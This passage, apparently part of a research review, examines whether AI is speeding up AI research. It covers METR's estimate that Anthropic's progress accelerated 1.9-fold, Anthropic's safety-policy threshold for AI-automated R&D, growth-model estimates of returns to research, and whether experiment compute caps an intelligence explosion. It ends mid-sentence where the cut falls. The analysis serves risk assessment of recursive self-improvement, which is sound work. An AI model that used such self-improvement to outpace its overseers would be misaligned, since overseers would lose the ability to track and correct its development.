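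Scores for individual labs support something closer to the first case. After METR's report, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist compared the labs' records on Epoch's public index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. So for much of METR's comparison period, OpenAI had already sped up and Anthropic had not. Anthropic's new pace is somewhat faster than OpenAI's, which let it catch up and take the lead on the index.

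On this account, each lab doubled its pace once, at a different time, so the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. A change of leader can also make a combined trend accelerate even if no single lab accelerates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this for revenue. Sales at the frontier companies he counts, which exclude Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

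METR could settle much of this by publishing a separate trend for each developer, based on tests that none of them had seen. Without those trends, METR's figure of 1.9 is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up but poor evidence that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals.

### What other measures show

Epoch AI had already looked for an acceleration across the industry in April 2026. It used four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. This guards against picking a dramatic curve that fits the past well but forecasts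 badly.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Across those three, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, predicted progress best. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted progress well, so Epoch could not rule out that progress keeps getting faster.

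WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and labs have not focused on these conditions in their recent reinforcement learning. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But if the result is right, the faster progress depends on what labs train their models to do.

Epoch's public index provides more recent evidence. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous high, which is more than a third of a year's progress at that rate. OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch fixes at 150, in August 2025. The best score has risen 24 points in the 15 months since then, or about 19 points a year, which is 1.4 times Epoch's trend.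 This ratio agrees with METR's figure for all developers, but a calculation from two models is unreliable, and ending it at a record-setting model tends to make progress look faster. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record about a week later, so the rapid progress was not limited to Anthropic.

Time horizons have also been growing faster. METR found in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about five hours in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which takes 2.8 doublings in eight months, or one about every three months. This comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between. Doublings may also get easier as tasks get longer, if a model that can stay on track for ten hours needs little more skill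 to do so for twenty.

Measures of AI capability are becoming less reliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's latest tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. They found that these skills are improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that scores on a capability index may tend to form straight lines whatever the underlying progress, because evaluators build new benchmarks in response to new models. If so, the index could hide or exaggerate an acceleration.

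### Larger models and more compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so its contribution was part of the old trend. If a lab's compute grew fourfold a year both before and after that date, it would add about the same number of points each year, and something else would have to explain the acceleration. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, which outsiders have not seen, so readers have to take this finding on trust.

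A single very large model could still lift the scores without changing the pace of progress afterward. Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than Opus, previously Anthropic's top class. Mowshowitz thought one could reasonably argue from public models alone that scores jumped at Mythos and then rose at the old rate. But the newer unreleased models in METR's data continue along the steeper line, which a single jump cannot explain. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic model report.

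A jump followed by a steeper slope also fits well. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope after it was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised this to 1.69. Size is also an incomplete explanation, because the smaller Opus models have been improving at about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. Anthropic may be training them on Mythos's outputs. If so, some of their gain comes from distillation and should slow once they get close to Mythos.

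### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The strongest alternative to the AI explanation is the growth of reinforcement learning, which labs could for a while scale up much faster than their total compute. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Popst argues that labs are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, and that the resulting acceleration may be temporary. nostalgebraist applies the same idea to Anthropic, whose pace doubled. This could be because it began large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

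This can happen without total training compute growing any faster. Suppose a lab's total grows fourfold each year, from 100 units to 400 and then 1,600. If the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 5% to half in the first year, compute for reinforcement learning grows fortyfold, from 5 units to 200. The next year it could grow at most eightfold, even if the lab spent the whole total on it. METR's finding about the growth of training compute therefore does not rule out a shift within the total, although METR did see how much compute went into each kind of training.

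The timing also shows that capability can accelerate without much help from AI. Popst notes that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index came at least 18 months before coding tools sped up researchers. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its break. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore works only if Anthropic was slow to scale up this kind of training after starting it. That is possible, but the public record does not show whether it happened, though the redacted data may.

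The explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic has only had its reasoning speed-up, its pace should stay near the new level or fall back as the easy gains run out. If better models are speeding up the work on their successors, the pace should keep rising. A year of data is not yet enough to show which explanation is right. The pace may have nearly doubled at once and stayed there, or it may have risen steadily all year. For a steady rise to average 1.9 times the old pace, the feedback rate would have to be about 1.2 a year, and the pace would now be more than three times the old one. dprkay's guess lies between these cases, at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and 2 times more recently.

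### Benchmarks and a slow comparison period

Labs can train their models on tasks that resemble benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists this among the reasons METR gave why its estimate could be too high. This is a particular concern when an index is made mostly of a lab's own tests. However, nostalgebraist sees the same late-2025 break in Epoch's public index, so tuning to Anthropic's private benchmarks cannot fully explain it. Tuning to public benchmarks might explain more. But tuning would steepen the trend only if it had increased, since a constant amount would raise old and new scores alike.

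The choice of comparison period has a more predictable effect. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes its acceleration since then look larger. If it had been gaining 20 points a year instead of 15, the present 29 points a year would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45. This would also bring METR's estimate for Anthropic close to its estimate for all developers.

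Late reinforcement learning and a slow starting period could together account for much of the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. The 1.4 is harder to explain away, because other labs had introduced reasoning models well before October 2025, so their earlier trends already include much of the gain from those models.

### How much AI contributes

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If the pace has doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, AI would account for 12 of the extra 15 points. Without it, Anthropic would be gaining 18 points a year, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace has increased only by a factor of 1.4, the same 80% share would mean AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

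METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring among the eleven researchers METR quotes. A third researcher favoured an explanation that was published only as a "redacted non-AI factor". dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so growth like that can explain a steeper trend only if hiring has sped up or the new people are unusually good.

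AI's work at Anthropic suggests that its contribution to any speedup in capability growth is more likely moderate than dominant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

The figures from inside the labs fit this picture reasonably well. Kwa's central estimate was that Anthropic's researchers produce about 2.5 times as much with AI as without it. By a rule of thumb he borrowed from Greenblatt, this makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same as METR's two guesses imply. The agreement is weaker evidence because each calculation includes at least one guessed number. Cotra, working backwards, estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a labour speed-up of perhaps tenfold.

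AI is therefore probably a substantial cause of Anthropic's present pace. A speedup of 1.3 to 1.7 times seems a fair estimate, but the public evidence would also fit a smaller one.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

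- It observes or expects progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied on a small staff survey with vague questions, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

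Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

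Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. Both can be true, because research can go twice as fast while the models it produces are still safe enough to use.

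In early November, Anthropic said in the securities filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, replied on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have met it already. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

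Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's measurement does not quite establish it. The policy compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate in the past, whereas METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period. If Anthropic once sustained 20 points a year, it would need 40 to meet the threshold by observation, well above the 29 on METR's graph. The second condition is easier to satisfy, since AI need only be a plausible cause.

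Anthropic's amendment is a limited concession. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company could declare the threshold met without agreeing that its pace had already doubled. It was also writing for investors, who may welcome faster progress and whom it has to warn about risks. The filing is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of how fast its models have been improving.

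## Whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to find

Two opposing effects determine whether AI-assisted research keeps speeding up. Better AI adds research effort, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of this problem to explain economic growth, and most forecasts of self-improving AI now use a version of it.

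### The growth model

Let *A* be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much useful work the lab gets from a given amount of hardware. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

dA/dt = c·A^(1−b)·R^m

The left side is the speed at which the software improves, and *c* is a constant that sets the timescale. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* were zero, constant effort would bring the same percentage gain every year. With *b* at 0.5, constant effort makes each doubling of *A* take 41% longer than the last. The exponent *m* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so with *m* at 0.7, twice the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast.

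A lab that relies on people has to keep hiring to maintain its pace of progress. With these values, its research effort must grow 64% a year for its software level to double every year.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(m−b), so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(m−b). Progress speeds up if *m* is larger than *b*, which is the same as *r* = *m*/*b* being greater than 1. This *r* is the same as the returns to research, because when effort grows steadily, *A* doubles *m*/*b* times for every doubling of cumulative effort.

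With *m* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.5, *r* is 1.4. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.62, and harder ideas cut it by a factor of 1.41. The growth rate ends up 15% higher, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. With *m* at 0.35, *r* is 0.7. The extra researchers now raise the growth rate by a factor of only 1.27, which doesn't make up for the harder ideas, and the next doubling takes about 11% longer. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, they soon diverge:

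| Doubling of the software level | Time with r = 1.4 (months) | Time with r = 0.7 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 30.6 |
| All ten together | 70 | 200 |

In the faster case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many doublings would take only 93 months. No software can become infinitely efficient, so the model must stop applying before then. In the slower case, AI does all the research and keeps improving itself, but progress still slows down. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Good's inference from self-improving machines to an intelligence explosion therefore needs an extra premise about *r*.

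The value of *r* shows whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. If *m* were 0.35 and *b* 0.25, *r* would again be 1.4, but each doubling would take only 7% less time than the last.

### What partial automation changes

In today's labs people still do part of the research, so doubling *A* does not double *R*. If AI and people contribute equally in the Cobb–Douglas formula and the number of people stays fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies total effort by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. This is equivalent to halving *m*, so the slower column of the table applies to a lab with *m* at 0.7. With *r* at 1.4, progress keeps accelerating on its own only once AI's share of the work exceeds 1/1.4, or about 71%. While that share is rising, progress can also speed up even if *r* is below 1, because each newly automated task adds effort.

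In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) directly models how the share of research tasks that AI can do changes, and separates this from AI's efficiency on those tasks. He finds that both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only the share grows, the lab spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

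He calculates one return for AI's share of tasks and another for efficiency, and both must exceed 1. He measures AI's share of tasks by how fast research could go if AI labour were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back. That maximum speed doubles about 3.45 times each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles only 1.07 times, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

The 3.45 figure depends on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He infers from the time people needed for 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. But METR's tasks are cleaner than real research, so the share of work left to people may shrink more slowly than he assumes.

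Cunningham and colleagues take a simpler approach, using Epoch's capability index. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional index point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the productivity gains engineers report. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4, while self-sustaining progress would require a factor of four. They think the 9% is rising, so AI could reach the threshold soon. But the current figure may be too high because it relies on engineers' own reports.

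Progress could also rise above the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce "growth spurts". For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has used up such gains, progress depends on the parts it improves less easily. Better models may also take longer to check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. A year or two of acceleration at one lab is therefore weak evidence that *r* is above 1.

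### Estimates of r

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This is easy to calculate, but good data are scarce.

For the US economy as a whole, *r* is far below 1. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated it at about 0.32, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* At that value, the economy needs almost nine times as much cumulative research to double its productivity. Epoch's replication gave 0.25, which would require sixteen times as much. Bloom's team also found that ideas were getting harder to find in individual industries, from farming to semiconductors. If AI research were like research in general, automating it would bring a burst of progress that soon slowed.

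Software seems to have higher returns. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

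They also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. All four medians were above 1, but each estimate was based on only one average growth rate. Epoch AI gives these results less weight than the chess result.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch, applied the method to language models. Their central estimate of *r* was 1.89 when they measured research effort by the number of published papers. They then measured it by OpenAI's staff and compute, which had grown faster than the number of papers. Their inputs for that calculation give an *r* of about 0.96. Switching between two reasonable measures of effort therefore moves *r* from well above the threshold to just below it.

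Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is closer to what the growth model needs because it draws on the compute needed to use a model, which limits how many AI researchers a lab can run on fixed chips. Most studies track the compute needed to train a model. His main source follows the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. He combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at frontier labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, so *r* is barely above 1.

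| What improved | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's efficiency | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Training efficiency in computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Training efficiency of language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Training efficiency of language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | Not given |
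| Efficiency of AI, mainly in use | Staff at frontier labs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Researchers at Forethought are more confident that *r* is high. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it between 1 and 4 in 2025, and Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson judged the returns "comfortably good enough" for accelerating progress, provided that a shortage of compute for experiments does not prevent it. That condition is important because Ho and Whitfill calculate that allowing for experiment compute could cut their estimates by two-thirds.

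These studies make an *r* near 1 plausible but do not establish whether it is above or below 1. When Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from the published ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against treating this figure as a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the existing evidence.

### What software progress consists of

Many estimates of *r* assume the training compute needed for a given result falls to a third of its former level each year. In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI suggests it falls to about a tenth, with an 80% interval from a half to a fiftieth. At that rate, efficiency doubles 3.3 times a year instead of 1.6, which would roughly double those estimates of *r*.

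But much of this progress may not come from discovering new methods. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At a tenfold gain each year, training would have become about a million times as efficient over that period, and the two models' designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large.

Better data probably accounts for a large part of the gain. Labs now filter web text carefully, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. Distillation can make the gain look larger. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% figure excludes the teacher's own training compute, so it exaggerates how much less compute a lab would need if it had no stronger model to learn from.

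A few methods also give larger efficiency gains as a lab uses more compute. Epoch AI cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 computing operations, and 26 times as efficient when it used thirty times as many. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing, a better choice of how much data to use for a model of a given size.

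The extrapolation is a weak point because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, five orders of magnitude below the scale it extrapolates to. If the pattern holds, though, efficiency rises whenever a lab trains larger models, even if its researchers discover nothing new.

Most estimates of *r* treat all of that gain as the result of research effort. If a lab's efficiency grows tenfold a year and its research effort grows 2.4-fold, this gives an *r* of 2.6. But if half the doublings in efficiency came from using existing methods at larger scale, the *r* for research itself is only 1.3, and if three-quarters did, it is about 0.7. The gains from scale would stop if training compute were fixed, as it is in the growth model.

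Gains from data might continue, since AI can filter text, check answers and build practice environments. Scale is therefore a bigger problem for the acceleration argument than data. Automated researchers might also find methods that work much better at the same scale, but Epoch's essay argues that such methods are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. Its author now thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year after AI research is automated.

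### Experiments that could narrow the range

More historical data of the same kind may not settle *r*. Compute, staff and spending on data have all grown together, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. Ideas also cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer and came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the research that led to them. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise *r*, because academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than the labs'.

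The model itself may also fail at such speeds. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automated AI research could multiply effort a thousandfold. With unlimited researchers, the model predicts unlimited progress at once, although researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. It also counts researchers without accounting for how much more a smarter one contributes, even though unlimited copies of GPT-2 would add almost nothing to AI research.

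Ho and Whitfill therefore propose controlled experiments. To measure how much progress comes from data, researchers could train models with old and new methods on both old and new data. If the old method does nearly as well as the new one on the new data, better data explain most of the gain. Historical comparisons can't separate the effects of methods and data, because labs usually changed both at once.

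They also suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. If researchers with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, software could keep improving on fixed hardware. Without random assignment, compute would look more useful than it is, because labs normally give the most compute to their most promising projects.

Further experiments would check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. If they do, AI researchers could make discoveries cheaply. Only a few companies could afford to run this test at the scale of a frontier model.

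Labs could also help by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They found no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI researchers. Tadepalli calculates that knowing only the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, compared with 24% for all his other inputs combined.

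### A leader and a follower on the same curve

Two equal labs that follow the same curve and learn nothing from each other keep a constant lag, so *r* affects only the capability gap between them. Suppose the follower starts 12 months behind, which is one doubling of the software level. If ten index points take ten times the effective compute, one doubling is worth three points. By the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, the gap depends strongly on *r*:

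| r | Gap at the start (points) | Gap after the leader's tenth doubling (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.1 | 12 |

The gap between the leader and the follower widens if *r* is above 1 and shrinks if *r* is below 1. In the second case it shrinks even if the follower copies nothing, because the leader's progress slows first, but the follower never overtakes the leader.

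Rivals can copy a few important methods quickly, and researchers published two of them, the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing. But Epoch's findings about software progress suggest that a rival with fewer chips would gain less from such methods if they save the most compute in the largest training runs.

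## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speed-up

A lab that gains thousands of AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments will have far more ideas than it can test. Tadepalli's calculation of the returns to research leaves this problem out because his model covers only how well AI can replace human thinking.

The lab could make better use of its chips, for example by stopping failing experiments early. Sceptics of a software-driven explosion accept this but expect such improvements to run out. Each new idea would then take more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow. How soon that happens depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

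### How low the ceiling could be

If every idea needed a fixed number of experiments, extra researchers would be useless once all the chips were busy. If careful thought could replace most experiments, extra researchers would always help. Economists describe these cases, and those in between, with a single formula. It assumes that one input is equally easy to swap for the other whatever the amounts, a property called constant elasticity of substitution:

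Y = [a·L^p + (1 − a)·K^p]^(1/p)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour (human and AI) and *K* is experiment compute, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight *a* reflects how much labour matters relative to compute, and *p* reflects how easily one can replace the other. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If *p* is negative, the scarcer input limits *Y*. The elasticity *σ* from Kwa's calculation equals 1/(1 − *p*), so a negative *p* means *σ* is below 1.

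Suppose *a* is 0.5, *p* is −0.5, *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit. The term L^p is then 1/√L, which approaches zero. This leaves 0.5 inside the brackets, and 0.5^(−2) is 4. However many AI researchers the lab adds, its software can't improve more than four times as fast as today.

| *p* | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | None |
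| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the four cases still give fairly similar speed-ups, so a lab could see a good speed-up for a year or two without learning which case it is in.

The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so with twice the chips and *p* at −0.5 it would be eight times today's pace. But labs have needed more compute every year to maintain the same pace, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency, labour and experiment compute have all been tripling every year, and AI labour suddenly becomes unlimited while compute keeps tripling. If *r* is 1 and the pace is proportional to research effort, progress jumps to four times its old pace. As the easier ideas run out, the pace falls, and after a year it is only 1.3 times the old one. The lab's software ends up four times as efficient as it would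 otherwise have been, a one-time gain equal to about 15 months of progress at the old pace. In this example, lasting acceleration would require compute to more than triple each year.

### What labs' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from labs' spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. They checked how much more research compute each lab used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price halves and compute per employee doubles, *σ* is 1. A value above 1 means compute easily replaces people, and a value below 1 means the lab needs both.

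Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which implies no ceiling on the speed-up. They then assumed that bigger models need bigger experiments, and counted the experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

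The same data can give opposite answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay level, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a lab uses 100 times as much research compute per employee. Compute use has risen by much more than the price has fallen, so *σ* is 2. Now suppose that the lab's largest training run has also become 100 times bigger. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, but the lab still runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced any of these more expensive experiments with researchers' time, so *σ* is zero.

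The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. In effect, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, and a wrong ratio would bias the results only if the true ratio changed over time.

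The first estimate is based on better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the analysis should not have changed the answer. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

The choice between them matters because, if *σ* is below 1 and chips are fixed, Whitfill and Wu show that software progress can explode only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. If each advance did, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but finds it unclear whether they must.

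Like Ho and Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising research teams' compute, but they would also vary labour, perhaps using AI agents to supply it cheaply. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. By the formula, twice the researchers would make progress 1.41 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas and 1.33 times as fast with *p* at −1. Managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so the survey probably would not help much. An experiment would have to multiply labour by a hundred or more to distinguish them, which only agents make affordable.

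### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Economists' estimates of *p* for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI's researchers used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, which would limit software progress to about six times today's pace. In his 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson argues that such estimates are weak evidence about AI research and that the limit is probably much higher.

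Part of Davidson's case is that the estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it a thousandfold or more. Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that use whatever they have plenty of, which moves *p* closer to zero. He thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. They might, but they would need to run experiments to find out which new ways of working produce better models.

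The estimates also account for the number of workers but not for how smart they are. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times. When Forethought interviewed researchers about having 30 fast-thinking copies of each employee, they expected compute to remain a bottleneck. Both answers can be right, because better judgement about which experiments to run may save more compute than faster thinking does.

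Davidson's most important argument is that a lab's compute for experiments effectively grows as its software improves. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Sceptics reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better methods don't increase their number, because labs use the same methods to train more capable frontier models. Davidson answers that frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so there has been room for fewer near-frontier experiments. He says progress should have slowed if those experiments were essential, but that it has continued without slowing.

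The historical argument is less decisive than it looks. The leading labs spent far more over those years, so each may have kept running as many near-frontier experiments as before, even as the world total fell. Staff numbers also grew, which could have hidden a slowdown. If the most valuable methods save compute mainly in very large runs, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, small experiments will often miss them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms add nothing beyond a certain point until training compute grows. They also point out that labs may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and that a lab with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

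Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. He has talked to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, and he considers a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, which excludes values of *p* below −0.3. This is an informed intuition, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit.

Finally, he argues that a lab needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as better data or better software around the model. But most of these routes also need chips, as do the AI systems doing the research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), daily agent use among OpenAI's heaviest users rose about sevenfold over one summer. A chip that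 runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so with a fixed stock of chips, more AI labour leaves less compute for experiments.

Davidson concludes that *p* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would slow progress only slightly at first, but could slow it greatly once labour had grown 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He has good reasons to distrust estimates of *p* from factories, but nobody has yet measured it for AI research well enough to replace them.

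### Working back from a doubled pace

If AI has already made progress much faster, very low ceilings must be wrong. Cotra took METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled and calculated how much AI must be speeding up its researchers:

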